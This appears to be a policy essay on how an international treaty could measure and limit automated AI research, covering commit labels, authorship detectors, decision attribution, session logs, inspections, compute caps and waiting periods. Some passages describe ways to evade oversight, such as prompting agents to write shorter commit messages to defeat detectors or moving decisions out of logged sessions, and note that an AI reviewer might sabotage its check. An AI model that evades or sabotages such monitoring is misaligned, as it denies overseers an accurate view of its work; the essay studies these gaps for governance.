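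Another disadvantage of the "mostly" threshold is that someone has to count the agent's lines, which requires the line-by-line records that commit attribution was supposed to make unnecessary. The "any" threshold requires knowing only whether the agent wrote any of the code, but it will probably cover most of the work at an AI company. It would cover 75% of the coding sessions in SWE-chat, whereas the "mostly" threshold would cover somewhere between 41% and 75%.

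Labels can also get separated from the code they describe. Jarmak warns that this can happen to trailers when someone squashes commits, copies code, or cherry-picks a commit (applies it to another branch). Jarmak thinks no single unit suits every purpose, and recommends labeling the smallest one whose label survives a team's normal workflow. A team can test this by putting labeled commits through rebases, squash merges and file moves, then checking which labels remain.

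### How many agent commits carry a label

Few commits in the most widely used open-source software carry an AI label. A scan of 5,682 GitHub codebases behind heavily used software packages checked for agents in the author and committer fields, AI co-authors, "Assisted-by" trailers that named an AI, and tool-specific labels. In the year to July 29, 2026, 17,279 of 589,798 commits (2.93%) had at least one of these. The monthly share rose from 0.48% in August 2025 to 5.32% in July 2026.

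Nearly all the growth came from people declaring an AI's help. Commits with an agent as the author or committer made up 0.40% of the total at the start and 0.41% at the end, so counting only those would have missed the increase. Ten codebases supplied 41% of all labeled commits, and most active codebases had none.

The result depends heavily on which projects are sampled. With the same narrow rules, the scan found labels on 3.57% of commits in its main sample during the first half of 2026 and on 0.54% in a separate group of fifteen large projects. Some unlabeled commits probably involved undeclared agent use. Of the 353 codebases that contained instruction files for coding agents, 125 had no labeled commit all year, although such a file doesn't prove that anyone used an agent.

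Coverage can be much better inside a company. Barazany's team at Nayax ran a pilot of Claude Code with 30 to 40 engineers, who had no reason to hide their use of AI. A script found a Claude trailer on 65% of commits, but Barazany estimates from follow-up conversations that the real share of AI-written commits was closer to 80%. Some engineers had worked entirely with Claude Code and then committed the result by hand out of habit, which left out the trailer. If that estimate is right, the labels caught roughly four in five AI-written commits.

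To correct for the agent-written code that labels miss, a regulator would need to know the labels' coverage, which Jarmak tried and failed to estimate. An initial measurement found trailers on 14.5% of the work and produced an exploratory range for the total agent share. A preregistered replication, with its plan fixed in advance, couldn't estimate how much agent-written code lay beyond the labeled commits. Jarmak discarded the range and now reports only the 14.5%.

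Researchers usually treat the number of labeled commits as a minimum, but it can be too high if some labels are wrong. TechRadar reported that in 2026 Visual Studio Code added "Co-authored-by: Copilot" to commits by programmers who hadn't used Copilot, some of whom had switched off its chat features. Microsoft reversed the change in version 1.119. Under the "any" threshold, a bug like this could suddenly push a company over a limit.

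Some companies try to fill the gaps with activity data. GitKraken, which makes tools for software teams, describes one such measure in *AI-Assisted Percentage*. It counts a change as AI-assisted if the change has an AI trailer, or if the programmer used a connected AI tool within a set time of the change, 60 minutes by default. The percentage is the number of lines in AI-assisted changes divided by the total number of changed lines.

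GitKraken acknowledges faults in this method. Code that a programmer writes unaided gets the AI label if Claude is running in another window, and code may not get the label if the programmer used AI two hours before committing. Because the measure counts lines, one huge change can also dominate the result. If a manager changes the 60-minute margin, the software also recalculates past percentages.

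The rule is even looser for pull requests. The relevant period runs from the first commit to the merge, plus the margin, so one question to an AI tool can cause a pull request that was open for a week to be labeled in full. At an AI company, where most engineers presumably use agents every day, nearly everything would be labeled. The measure may help a manager see whether staff are adopting AI, but it would be a poor basis for a legal limit.

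### Identifying unlabeled commits

An inspector could also try to recognize agents' work from its content. Much of the research on this uses AIDev, a public dataset of GitHub pull requests. Recent classifier studies use a subset with 33,580 pull requests from five agents and 6,618 labeled as human. AIDev identifies Copilot and Devin by their own accounts, Cursor by its identity as committer, and OpenAI's Codex by the way it connects to GitHub. Claude Code works under the programmer's account, so AIDev can identify it only by its trailer. If the programmer removes the trailer, the pull request may be labeled as human.

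This has already happened with other markers of AI use. Ghaleb (2026), in *AgenTag*, searched the 6,618 "human" pull requests for explicit evidence such as AI trailers and links to agent sessions, and found it in 334 (5.0%). A classifier without access to these markers rated 10.5% of the human group as more likely to be an agent's work. Ghaleb treats that figure as an upper bound, but the classifier would miss pull requests that an agent wrote in a convincingly human style.

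The highest reported accuracy is for telling agents apart, which is easier than telling agents from people. *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* (Ghaleb, 2026) reports a classifier, trained on AIDev, that distinguished five agents with an F1 of 97.2%. The data contained no human pull requests, so the classifier would have assigned any human's work to one of the agents. Codex, which is easy to recognize, makes up 65% of the data and raises the average, but the classifier found only 57% of Claude Code's pull requests.

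Classifiers recognize agents partly from markers that label their work. In the later *AgenTag* experiments, a classifier that read the text of pull requests and commit messages scored 0.72 on Claude Code with all the markers present and 0.45 after Ghaleb removed them. Its scores on Codex and Copilot hardly changed, because their work has other recognizable patterns. For example, 97% of Copilot's pull requests begin with a commit called "Initial plan".

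*AgenTag* also tests whether a classifier can tell if an agent or a person wrote a change. The classifier reached an F1 of 0.89 on equal numbers of each, but its usefulness depends on how common agent work is. Suppose it classifies 89% of each group correctly, and agents wrote 59 of 1,000 pull requests. It would correctly flag about 53 of the agents' pull requests and wrongly flag about 104 of the humans', so about a third of the flagged pull requests would be agents' work.

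Horikawa and colleagues collected 7.8 million commits and labeled a commit as an agent's if it had a recognized agent account or trailer. They left out Codex because their rules couldn't identify its commits. Then they removed the labels and tested detectors on codebases absent from the training data, where agents had made 5.9% of the commits. The best detector found 50% of the agents' commits, and 33% of the commits it flagged were made by agents.

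The 33% may be too low, since some of the commits labeled human could be undeclared agent work. For example, if 5% of those commits were agent work and the detector flagged half of that 5%, about 60% of its flags would be correct. The researchers don't know how inaccurate their labels are, or whether the errors make the detectors look better or worse.

A more serious problem is that the detectors mostly recognize long commit messages. In a typical codebase, Claude Code's messages had a median of 73 words and people's had 10. One of the researchers' detectors gave a Claude Code commit a higher score than a human's 79% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Among commits of similar size with messages of similar length, the figure fell to 54%. Using a more capable model didn't solve the problem, since GPT-6 Sol, a recent OpenAI model, did about as well overall as the purpose-built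 detectors. A company could probably defeat such detectors by telling its agents to write shorter messages.

Detectors also perform poorly on agents that weren't in their training data. When the researchers left Claude Code out of the training data and set the detector's threshold using the other agents, the detector found only 0.5% of Claude Code's commits. AI companies use internal agents that outsiders can't train a detector on, so an inspector should expect this kind of failure. A detector trained in June 2025 also became much worse at recognizing Copilot by May 2026, probably because fewer of Copilot's commits followed its usual template. It then partly recovered without retraining.

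Horikawa and colleagues recommend using detectors to choose which commits to examine and recorded labels to establish authorship. Detectors would help an inspector with limited time. Among the 1% of commits that one detector rated most suspicious, agents had written 32%, about five times the overall rate. The researchers also want agents to record their involvement in signed data that survives squashing, instead of in a trailer that anyone can delete.

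At a leading AI company, most of the errors would instead be agents' changes that the classifier labeled as human. Suppose agents wrote 800 of 1,000 changes and the classifier again got 89% of each group right. It would flag 734 changes, and 97% of those flags would be correct. But of the 266 changes it labeled as human, 88 would be agents' work, or one in three. The estimated total of 73% would be fairly close to the true 80%, and an inspector who knew the error rates could correct it. The inspector would need to measure those rates for the company's own agents, using commits whose authorship was already known.

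## Attributing changes by who made the decisions

Decision attribution assigns a change to whoever chose its goal and method and decided to accept it, regardless of who typed it. Unlike counting lines or commits, this approach can attribute example 5 to the agent, because the agent ran the experiments and picked the value.

The argument for this approach builds on Toner and colleagues' distinction between engineers' tasks and scientists' tasks. Anthropic reports in its essay on automating its own work that writing code and running experiments now take almost no human time, although they still use computing power. If typing takes so little of people's time, we learn little about who did the research from knowing who typed a line, just as we learn little about who wrote a book from the typist's name.

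In the same essay, Anthropic also argues that big ideas in AI arrive years apart, and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If so, a company could speed up enormously while its people still made all the important decisions, because each person would direct far more work than before. Decision attribution would still label that work as human, so it might do little to slow AI progress.

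Who makes the decisions may still affect how fast research progresses. Chan, Padarath and colleagues point out in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) that one remaining human task, such as setting the research direction, could hold back a company that had automated everything else. Automating that last task might speed up progress dramatically while hardly changing most measures of automation. A measure of who decides would be more likely to detect that change.

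### The decisions in a change

A typical change to an AI company's code involves at least five decisions:

- **Goal:** which problem to work on.
- **Approach:** how to tackle it, including which experiments to run.
- **Implementation:** how to write the code.
- **Interpretation:** what the results mean and whether to trust them.
- **Acceptance:** whether to use the change.

The table shows who made each decision in the five examples, next to the AI share of lines under the last-editor rule. It assumes that the researcher in example 2 tested the result, that the agent in example 4 checked that the program still worked, and that the researcher in example 5 asked the agent for a better setting.

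| Example | Goal | Approach | Implementation | Interpretation | Acceptance | AI share of lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autocomplete | Person | Person | Mostly person | Person | Person | 30% |
| 2. Edited draft | Person | Person | Both | Person | Person | 65% |
| 3. Approved unchanged | Agent | Agent | Agent | Agent | Person | 100% |
| 4. Agent reformats human code | Person | Person | Agent | Agent | Person | 100% |
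| 5. Typed training setting | Person | Agent | Both | Agent | Person | 0% |

In example 3, the agent made every decision except whether to accept the code, so attributing the change by decisions gives the same result as counting lines, unless acceptance outweighs the other four decisions combined. If the person had first written a page setting out the task and the method, and the agent had then produced the same 400 lines, the line count would still be 100% AI, even though the person would have made three of the five decisions.

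In example 5, the line count and the decisions clearly conflict, but counting decisions doesn't settle the attribution, because the person made two, the agent made two and they shared one. A rule that prioritizes goal and acceptance would attribute the change to the person, while one that prioritizes approach and interpretation would attribute it to the agent. The second result seems closer to the truth, since asking for a better setting takes no research.

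Goals are also hard to define precisely because they come in layers. Anthropic describes how its employees progress from fixing a broken export button, to investigating why a network slows down under heavy load, to deciding what a team should build next quarter. Each goal leaves more decisions to the person who receives it than the one before. The broadest goal is nearly always set by a human, even if it is only "make the next model better", so a rule that credits whoever set it would classify almost everything as human.

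A project that Anthropic published in April 2026 shows how much it matters who made the decisions. The company asked a group of Claude agents to work on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. The goal was to close the gap between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of it in roughly a week, while the agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing power.

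People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the agents designed every experiment. The result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models, but the work was plainly research. Under a rule that attributes work to whoever set the broadest goal, it would count as human. A treaty on automated AI research that excluded this project would miss much of what it was meant to cover.

### Epoch AI's scale

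Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026) offers a way to grade the agent's role instead of choosing between "human" and "agent". The research organization, which tracks AI progress, listed more than sixty AI research tasks and rated how far current AI automates each one.

| Level | Name | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not used | Adds nothing |
| 1 | Marginal | Helps now and then with lookups, brainstorming or polishing text, without changing how people do the work |
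| 2 | Assists | Speeds up or improves parts of the task, while a person mostly drives and reviews everything |
| 3 | Collaborates | Does large chunks under close direction, while a person makes the calls and joins the pieces together |
| 4 | Leads | Completes most of the task from a high-level request, while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the output |
| 5 | Autonomous | Does the whole task with little or no human involvement |

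The boundary between levels 3 and 4 is the important one for attributing decisions, because that is where most choices about the approach pass from the person to the agent. Example 2 is at level 3. Example 3 is somewhere between levels 4 and 5, because the agent chose its own task but a person approved the result. Examples 4 and 5 would both be at level 4, although one tidies up code and the other could change the company's next model. The scale measures how much of a task the agent handles, so a regulator would need some other way to judge how much the task matters.

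Epoch AI's researchers did the rating themselves and call it "quite subjective". They had no access to the companies' internal records, but Anthropic has since applied the scale to its own work. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes the scale as one of several ways for the public to follow what happens inside AI companies. As of August 2026, Claude "leads" about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development and at least "collaborates" on over 90%.

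*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, describes how Anthropic got these figures. The company sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from July's internal work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude assigned the automation levels, rating none of the work as fully autonomous. In February, Claude had led less than 1% of the work.

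Using a second Claude is better than having the first grade its own findings, but the two could easily share blind spots, and the company they are assessing made both. The rise from under 1% to 26% may also exaggerate the change in daily work. A task that moves from just below level 4 to just above it adds its full weight to the total, so many small shifts in the same period could look like a sudden jump.

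The figures are still useful, partly because they differ so much from the line count. Claude wrote more than 80% of Anthropic's merged code in May but led only about a quarter of the research and development in August. Both can be true because an engineer can direct Claude closely and still have it write nearly all the code.

"Leads" doesn't require anyone to understand the work. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) note that a person can supervise and approve a task, as level 4 requires, without knowing how the result works. They propose that independent auditors question researchers about their own projects. Their unit is a "contribution", such as a completed experiment or a new training recipe, which may span hundreds of commits. They hold whoever directed the work and accepted its results accountable for all of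 it, however much AI did.

Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor its measurements from inside the company, and METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, has already had some access. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines internal evidence on how much AI speeds up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations. A treaty inspector would probably run into both problems, and records of who chose which experiment are extremely sensitive commercially.

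### Other measures of who decides

Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures of research automation, three of which directly concern decisions. One is a survey about high-stakes choices, such as whether to launch a training run, how to divide computing power among teams and whether to release a model. The people involved would record whether AI produced the options they chose from, supplied analysis, drafted the documents or flagged a risk that changed the decision. They would also record whether they adopted an AI recommendation without significant changes, and how crucial the AI was overall.

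A company could add this survey to its existing approval forms. But the answers would depend on the researchers' own judgement, and Chan and colleagues expect some researchers to play down the AI's role to protect their reputations. A legal limit would give the company a reason to play it down too.

They also propose software that tracks how researchers spend their time. An AI system would look at a researcher's screen and sort the activity into categories such as designing experiments, directing an agent or reviewing its output. If researchers spent less and less time designing experiments while the company ran more of them, agents would probably be doing the designing. The software couldn't record time someone spent thinking about a problem on the way home, and employees might reasonably object to it. Time is also a rough measure of decision-making, because a person can make an important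 choice in a minute.

Chan and colleagues also suggest that companies list what agents may do without human approval, such as changing production code or starting a training run. This looks like the easiest of the three to check, since an inspector could compare the list with the permissions set in the company's systems. But the list shows what agents are allowed to decide, which may differ from what they actually decide. A company might grant exceptions freely, or its staff might approve every request without reading it.

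IFP suggests that companies publish how much computing power they use for experiments designed by AI and how much for those designed by people. Measuring computing power would give a large experiment more weight than a small one, which a count of decisions doesn't do. The company would have to decide who designed each experiment, and that can be unclear when a person has an idea and an agent turns it into a hundred variations.

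Large training runs could also dominate a measure based on computing power. Suppose a company spends 90% of its research computing power on one training run that people designed, and the other 10% on 1,000 small experiments that agents designed. Agents designed 10% of the research by computing power, but 99.9% by number of experiments. If the small experiments determined the settings for the large run, the 10% figure would greatly understate the agents' contribution.

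IFP also wants companies to disclose how often people review or intervene in each type of task. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) contains some data on this. The company used an AI classifier to judge whether its coding agents had succeeded at tasks from researchers, and grouped the tasks by how long a person would have needed. Over about six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours.

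People were still steering much of the longer work, but a large minority of the successful longer tasks needed no help after the initial request. In these tasks, the agent presumably made most of the choices about approach and implementation. The figures leave out tasks whose outcome the classifier couldn't determine, and those may well include the open-ended research that matters most here.

An intervention is also hard to interpret. A person may have rejected the agent's whole method or only reminded it to run the tests. Bodkin and colleagues add that someone can step in because they understand the code or just because they saw the output fail. A lack of interventions could mean that the agent was doing well or that nobody was watching.

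OpenAI also sorted its agents' output, measured in tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write), into Epoch AI's categories of research work. Output grew in every category between January and August 2026, but high-level planning remained a minimal share. OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities and judge which results to pursue. The token count is weak evidence for this because, like a line count, it gives little weight to short decisions. "Drop this experiment and scale up the other one" takes about ten tokens, while the code that follows may take thousands.

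### Could the agent be making the decision?

These measures would mean less if agents couldn't yet make good research decisions, because an inspector could then assume that people made most of the important choices. Anthropic tested this ability using real sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing.

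The company picked 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn. It showed various Claude models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, then judged whether the model or the researcher suggested the better next step. It preferred the suggestion of the best model from November 2025 51% of the time, and that of the best model from April 2026 64% of the time.

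Anthropic acknowledges that this comparison isn't fair, because it chose moments when the human had room to improve. So it ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move was already strong, and the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. This result also makes it less likely that the judge simply favors other Claude models.

Combining the two results gives a rough overall estimate. If half of all research decisions resembled the strong moves and half the wrong turns, the April model would win about 42% of the time. It would win more than half the time only if fewer than about a third of the researchers' moves were strong. None of these percentages is precise, because the judge could see where the researcher's choice led but had to guess where the model's would have led.

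A busy researcher might often accept the model's suggestion even at 42%, and today's models are probably better. Anthropic still thinks people are better at choosing problems, deciding which results to trust and recognizing dead ends, but an inspector can't safely assume that a person made the smaller decisions in between.

### Copyright and patent law

Two areas of US law already depend on whether a person contributed enough to something a machine helped make. One is copyright law, which requires a human author. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a federal appeals court rejected an application that named an AI system as the sole author of an image, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026. The ruling didn't settle how much a person has to contribute when they work with AI.

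The US Copyright Office addressed that question in a January 2025 report by considering who controlled the expression, meaning the particular words, images or code. It concluded that prompts alone don't give a person enough control over what current AI tools produce to claim copyright in it. A person can still claim the parts they made themselves, their creative changes to the AI's output, and their creative arrangement of it. The Office had earlier refused to register an image by the artist Jason Allen, who reported using at least 624 prompts, because he wouldn't give up his claim to the AI-generated parts.

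Although this test is about control, its results are often close to those of a line count. In example 2, the researcher could probably claim the 80 lines they wrote and perhaps the arrangement of the whole, but not the agent's 150 lines, even though the agent followed the researcher's design. This is because copyright protects expression but not ideas or methods. Research decisions are mostly about ideas and methods, so copyright is a poor model for a treaty.

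Patent law comes closer. A federal appeals court confirmed in *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022) that an inventor must be a human being. The test of inventorship is conception, which means forming a definite idea of the complete, working solution. A general goal or a research plan isn't enough. This test handles the problem of layered goals, because someone who only asks for a better model hasn't conceived an invention.

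Building or testing an invention also doesn't make someone its inventor. In *Burroughs Wellcome v. Barr Laboratories* (1994), scientists at a drug company had the idea of treating HIV with the drug AZT, and government scientists tested it for them. The court held that the company's scientists had conceived most of the disputed inventions before the test results came back, so the government scientists weren't joint inventors of those.

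By the same reasoning, the idea in example 5 was the researcher's if the researcher proposed the exact training setting and the agent's experiments only confirmed that it worked. If the researcher asked for a better setting and the agent found the value, the researcher didn't conceive it, despite typing it in. A single setting may not be patentable, but a treaty could still use this distinction.

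The US Patent and Trademark Office changed its guidance on AI in November 2025. Its 2024 guidance based inventorship on whether a person contributed significantly to an AI-assisted invention, using a test designed for joint inventors. The new guidance drops that test for a person working alone with AI, treats the AI as a tool like laboratory equipment, and bases inventorship on whether the person conceived the invention. This avoids measuring the AI's share, which suits a patent office better than a treaty meant to limit that share.

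Conception would also be hard to apply to everyday work. Many changes, such as the renaming in example 4, contain no invention. Patent lawyers may argue for years about who conceived one invention, and an AI company can merge thousands of changes a week. The Patent Office also normally accepts the inventors an applicant names unless it has reason to doubt them, which would be too much trust to place in a company close to a treaty limit.

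### What session logs record

Decisions leave fewer traces than code, and Git doesn't record who made them. Patent courts face a similar problem when deciding who conceived an invention. They require evidence beyond the inventor's own word, such as dated laboratory notebooks.

Supporters of decision attribution can reply that agents automatically keep something like a notebook, a session log that can contain the person's requests, the options the agent considered, the experiments it ran and the reasons it gave. Chan and colleagues argue that these logs make AI work easier to audit than equivalent human work. In example 5, the log would record that the agent tried different settings and recommended one.

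Companies can already sort these logs by the kind of work. Anthropic classifies Claude Code sessions into nine types, including planning a change and understanding an existing system as well as writing and fixing code. Epoch AI suggests separating "writing experiment code" from "deciding what experiment to run next", which is very close to the distinction a treaty would need.

However, classifying a session by topic doesn't show who made the decision. An agent might offer three options and recommend the first, and the researcher might reply "yes". The log would contain a human choice, even though the agent had defined the problem and suggested the answer. The survey by Chan and colleagues would identify this case, because it covers options that AI generated and recommendations that people adopted unchanged separately. A log classifier could use the same categories.

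Someone who moved the decision out of the log would be harder to catch. A researcher could get an agent's recommendation in one session and type it as an instruction in another. The second log would show a person choosing the method and an agent carrying it out. An inspector would need both logs and some way to connect them.

Agents can also write the requests. OpenAI's researchers use agents that start further agents. Bodkin and colleagues cite a July 2026 post in which Boris Cherny, the creator of Claude Code, describes Anthropic as moving toward a stage where Claude starts most agents. An inspector looking for the human decision behind a change might have to follow a chain of requests back to a person who asked for something much more general.

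People couldn't do this for every change. According to IT之家, Anthropic checked more than a billion agent decisions from August 2026 for dangerous actions. Its monitoring also flags about 100,000 session transcripts a week, of which roughly 50 reach a human reviewer. An inspector would have to rely on AI classifiers for most of the work and check a sample by hand, perhaps focusing on changes that went into large training runs.

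Even complete logs would be better evidence that an agent made a decision than that a person did. Researchers also make decisions in meetings or in their heads, and may give the agent only the conclusion. A one-line instruction could come from a month's thought or be copied from another AI system, and it would look the same in the log.

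## Restricting agents without asking who wrote the code

A treaty may not need an authorship test. It could ban certain kinds of AI research or limit what agents may do inside an AI company, regardless of who does the research or gets credit for the code. Several groups have proposed rules of both kinds since late 2025.

### Banning research by its content

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, contains a complete draft treaty. It is meant to stop anyone from building AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks until they can do so safely. The United States and China would lead a coalition that prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Training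 the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the upper limit, so the treaty would prohibit training it again.

A limit on training runs wouldn't stop progress by itself, because better algorithms get more out of the same computing power. The draft therefore restricts research too. *Article VIII* of a treaty text on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* uses the same scheme and lists five kinds of "Restricted Research":

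- better methods for creating frontier models, if they would improve the models' capabilities or make it more efficient to develop, deploy or use AI
- decentralized training methods, and methods suited to consumer hardware
- approaches to AI other than machine learning
- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

Decentralized training is on the list because it would let people train models where inspectors couldn't see them. An international body would classify each restricted activity as either banned or controlled, meaning allowed under monitoring, and could revise the categories as the technology changed. The article applies equally whether a person or an AI does the research.

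A follow-up, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), lists 28 ways to check that countries comply, from rewards for whistleblowers to sting operations. For companies that openly declare their work, Scher favors automated checks. An AI would screen all of a company's production and research code, and possibly its experiment logs and documents. It would report only suspected violations, to keep trade secrets from the inspectors. Other classifiers would screen employees' prompts to the company's models and the models' outputs. Human auditors could also work at the company full-time, as government inspectors have at every US nuclear power plant since 1978.

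Screening the code should work fairly well on 200 lines that implement a new training algorithm. It would probably miss example 5, where a reviewer would see one number replace another, as in many routine changes. The evidence is in the agent's experiments, so an inspector would need the experiment logs or the agent's session. Scher also mentions two problems with AI reviewers. Inspectors have to confirm that the review happens every time, and the reviewing AI must be hard to trick and must not sabotage the check.

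Small secret projects are a bigger worry. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) estimated the computing power behind 36 innovations used in two well-known models. Scher notes that about half of them needed less hardware than eight of Nvidia's H100 chips, and knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a cheat would eventually want a big cluster. Scher suggests that inspectors review the code of large training runs for previously unknown methods, which could catch some secret research when somebody tried to use it.

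### Inspecting whole companies

The other approach is to leave the research alone and restrict the agents. In *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026), Choussat and Khoja of the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, propose "whole-lab inspection", which would place American and Chinese inspectors inside each other's leading AI companies. The inspectors could question employees, examine data centers and read the company's messages, work logs, code and records of computing use, but they couldn't change anything. Choussat and Khoja say that most AI companies already record their employees' screens and keystrokes, so giving inspectors this access may mostly require granting read-only permissions.

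Inspectors with that much access could enforce several rules against automated research. They could limit how long agents work by themselves and stop AI systems from starting training runs or approving new releases. They could monitor how much computing power goes to internal inference, meaning the company's own use of its finished models. They could also check whether the jobs that use the most computing power are research on making AI more capable.

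Choussat and Khoja give no figures for any of these limits, which would have different effects. A time limit would require a person to check on the agents now and then, but a company could still run a thousand of them at once. Capping internal inference would restrict the total amount of agent work without requiring anyone to look at it. If only people could start training runs, a person would have to be present at one of the most expensive steps in the research, but may know little about the run.

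The obvious objection is that no company would show a foreign government its research. Choussat and Khoja reply that these secrets already leak through published papers and staff who change jobs, and that spies could steal much of the rest. They may be right about what a determined state can steal, but showing it the research would still save a rival the work of getting it.

### Computing caps and waiting periods

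*AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, combines inspection with limits on computing power. It is a recommendation, not a forecast. The United States and China agree to prevent a runaway cycle of AI improving AI, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Auditors work at declared data centers, and each country can be confident that at least 98.5% of the other's AI chips are at sites it can audit, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*.

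Plan A would make all AI research public, whereas *Article VIII* would forbid anyone from publishing or teaching banned research. Publication makes cheating easier to spot and gives companies less reason to invest in discoveries that their competitors will get for free. A critic in the plan's online discussion objected that somebody might publish an algorithm efficient enough to run a dangerous AI on modest hardware. A defender replied that restricting what researchers may say would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Both rules apply equally to people and agents, so the choice between them makes no difference to authorship.

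In August 2026, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* set out simpler rules that one government could impose alone. A company might have to use at least 70% of its computing power to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research that it publishes, which would leave 5% for making models more capable.

By November the group had turned this into a cap. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, illustrate it with a company that cuts capabilities research from 64% of its computing power to 19% and uses most of the difference to serve customers. Auditors would work from a log of everything the company's chips do. In the sample log on their website for the proposal, each entry gives the type of work, the user, the model, the data and the number of GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one AI chip used for one hour).

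The August proposals also include a lag, under which companies could use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026) describes a related rule called a freeze, which bars any model above a fixed level of capability from AI research. The paper also distinguishes a lag on a company's internal use from one that covers outside users as well. Under an internal-only lag, a company might be able to hire a contractor to do the same research with the new model.

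Dario Amodei has since endorsed a shorter version. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls for a legal speed limit to prevent "full recursive self-improvement", in which AI models build their own successors without human involvement. Amodei points out that AI companies already use models for mundane work, such as writing code to filter data, and that the law has to draw a line somewhere between such work and full self-improvement. Amodei proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a significantly more capable model can help improve future ones. The law would then restrict the newest models without anyone having to decide how much automation is too much.

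Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. The company promises not to use a new frontier model during that time for "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models", in a passage quoted in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) explains that safety and security work can continue. Häggström finds 14 days absurdly short. Amodei thinks that even a limited delay stops a new model from being used immediately to work on the next one, and that Anthropic may lengthen the wait, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself* (The Straits Times, 2026).

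None of these waits would slow AI progress very much. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days, because research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gets similar results for other milestones, estimating that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Larsen and Dean expect a 15% cap on capabilities research to cause a delay of about a year. But Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's model, and Lifland, Larsen and Dean publish with that group, so these estimates don't independently confirm one another.

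### What the rules would cover

To apply these rules to the five example changes, we assume that the code in examples 1, 2 and 3 adds a new training method that makes models more capable. We also assume that the agent in example 3 worked alone for six hours and the one in example 5 for two days, while the AI in the other examples needed only minutes, and that a single model that finished training a month ago did all the AI work. The four-hour limit in the table is also made up.

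| Rule | What an inspector would check | Examples covered |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on research by content | Code, experiment logs, training jobs | 1, 2, 3 and 5 |
| Four-hour limit on unattended work | Times of agents' actions and people's messages | 3 and 5 |
| No training runs started by agents | Agents' permissions, records of who launched each job | 5, and 3 if the agent tested its method |
| Cap on computing power for capabilities research | GPU-hours for each type of work | None by itself, though 5 probably uses the most |
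| Nine-month lag | Which model did each task, and what the task was for | 1, 2, 3 and 5 |
| 14-day wait | The same | None |

Every rule except the 14-day wait is at least relevant to example 5, which is 0% AI by line count. None of the rules covers example 4, which contains nearly half the lines in the five examples, unless someone argues that tidier code assists AI research. The rules therefore come much closer than a line count to identifying the changes that matter for AI progress.

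The rules for agents also need records that are easier to get than authorship records. A company has to know which jobs its chips are running and which accounts may start them, but it can operate without knowing who wrote each line. The inspector would still have to be sure that these records are complete. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that a company can evade nearly every limit on research by doing the prohibited work on computers that nobody monitors. This applies to waiting periods too, even though they don't mention computing power.

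Twelve lines of autocomplete are enough for the lag to cover example 1, because the AI Futures Project's wording includes any research that a newer model "conducted or assisted". If the company waited another eight months and then repeated the work with the same model, the lag would cover none of the five changes, not even the one in which an agent chose the task and wrote all the code. The lag makes sense if the danger comes from the newest models, but it does little for someone who wants people to direct the research.

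### Whether the authorship question disappears

A ban on research content removes the question of authorship, but it can't restrict automated research while permitting human research. If a researcher spends a month finding by hand the same training setting that the agent found in example 5, the ban has to treat the two discoveries alike. But the "Pacing the Frontier" letter concerned *automated* AI development, and a government that shared its aim might be happy to let people continue at their own speed. A cap on computing power for capabilities research has the same limitation, because an experiment uses the same number of GPU-hours whether a person or an agent designs it.

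Scher and colleagues could reply that they want to stop the research, and that a dangerous model is no safer if a person designed it. Scher also says that AI may be doing most, perhaps all, AI research by the time an agreement takes effect. There would then be little human research left to protect. This is a good defense of a treaty meant to halt progress toward superintelligence, but not of one meant only to slow automation.

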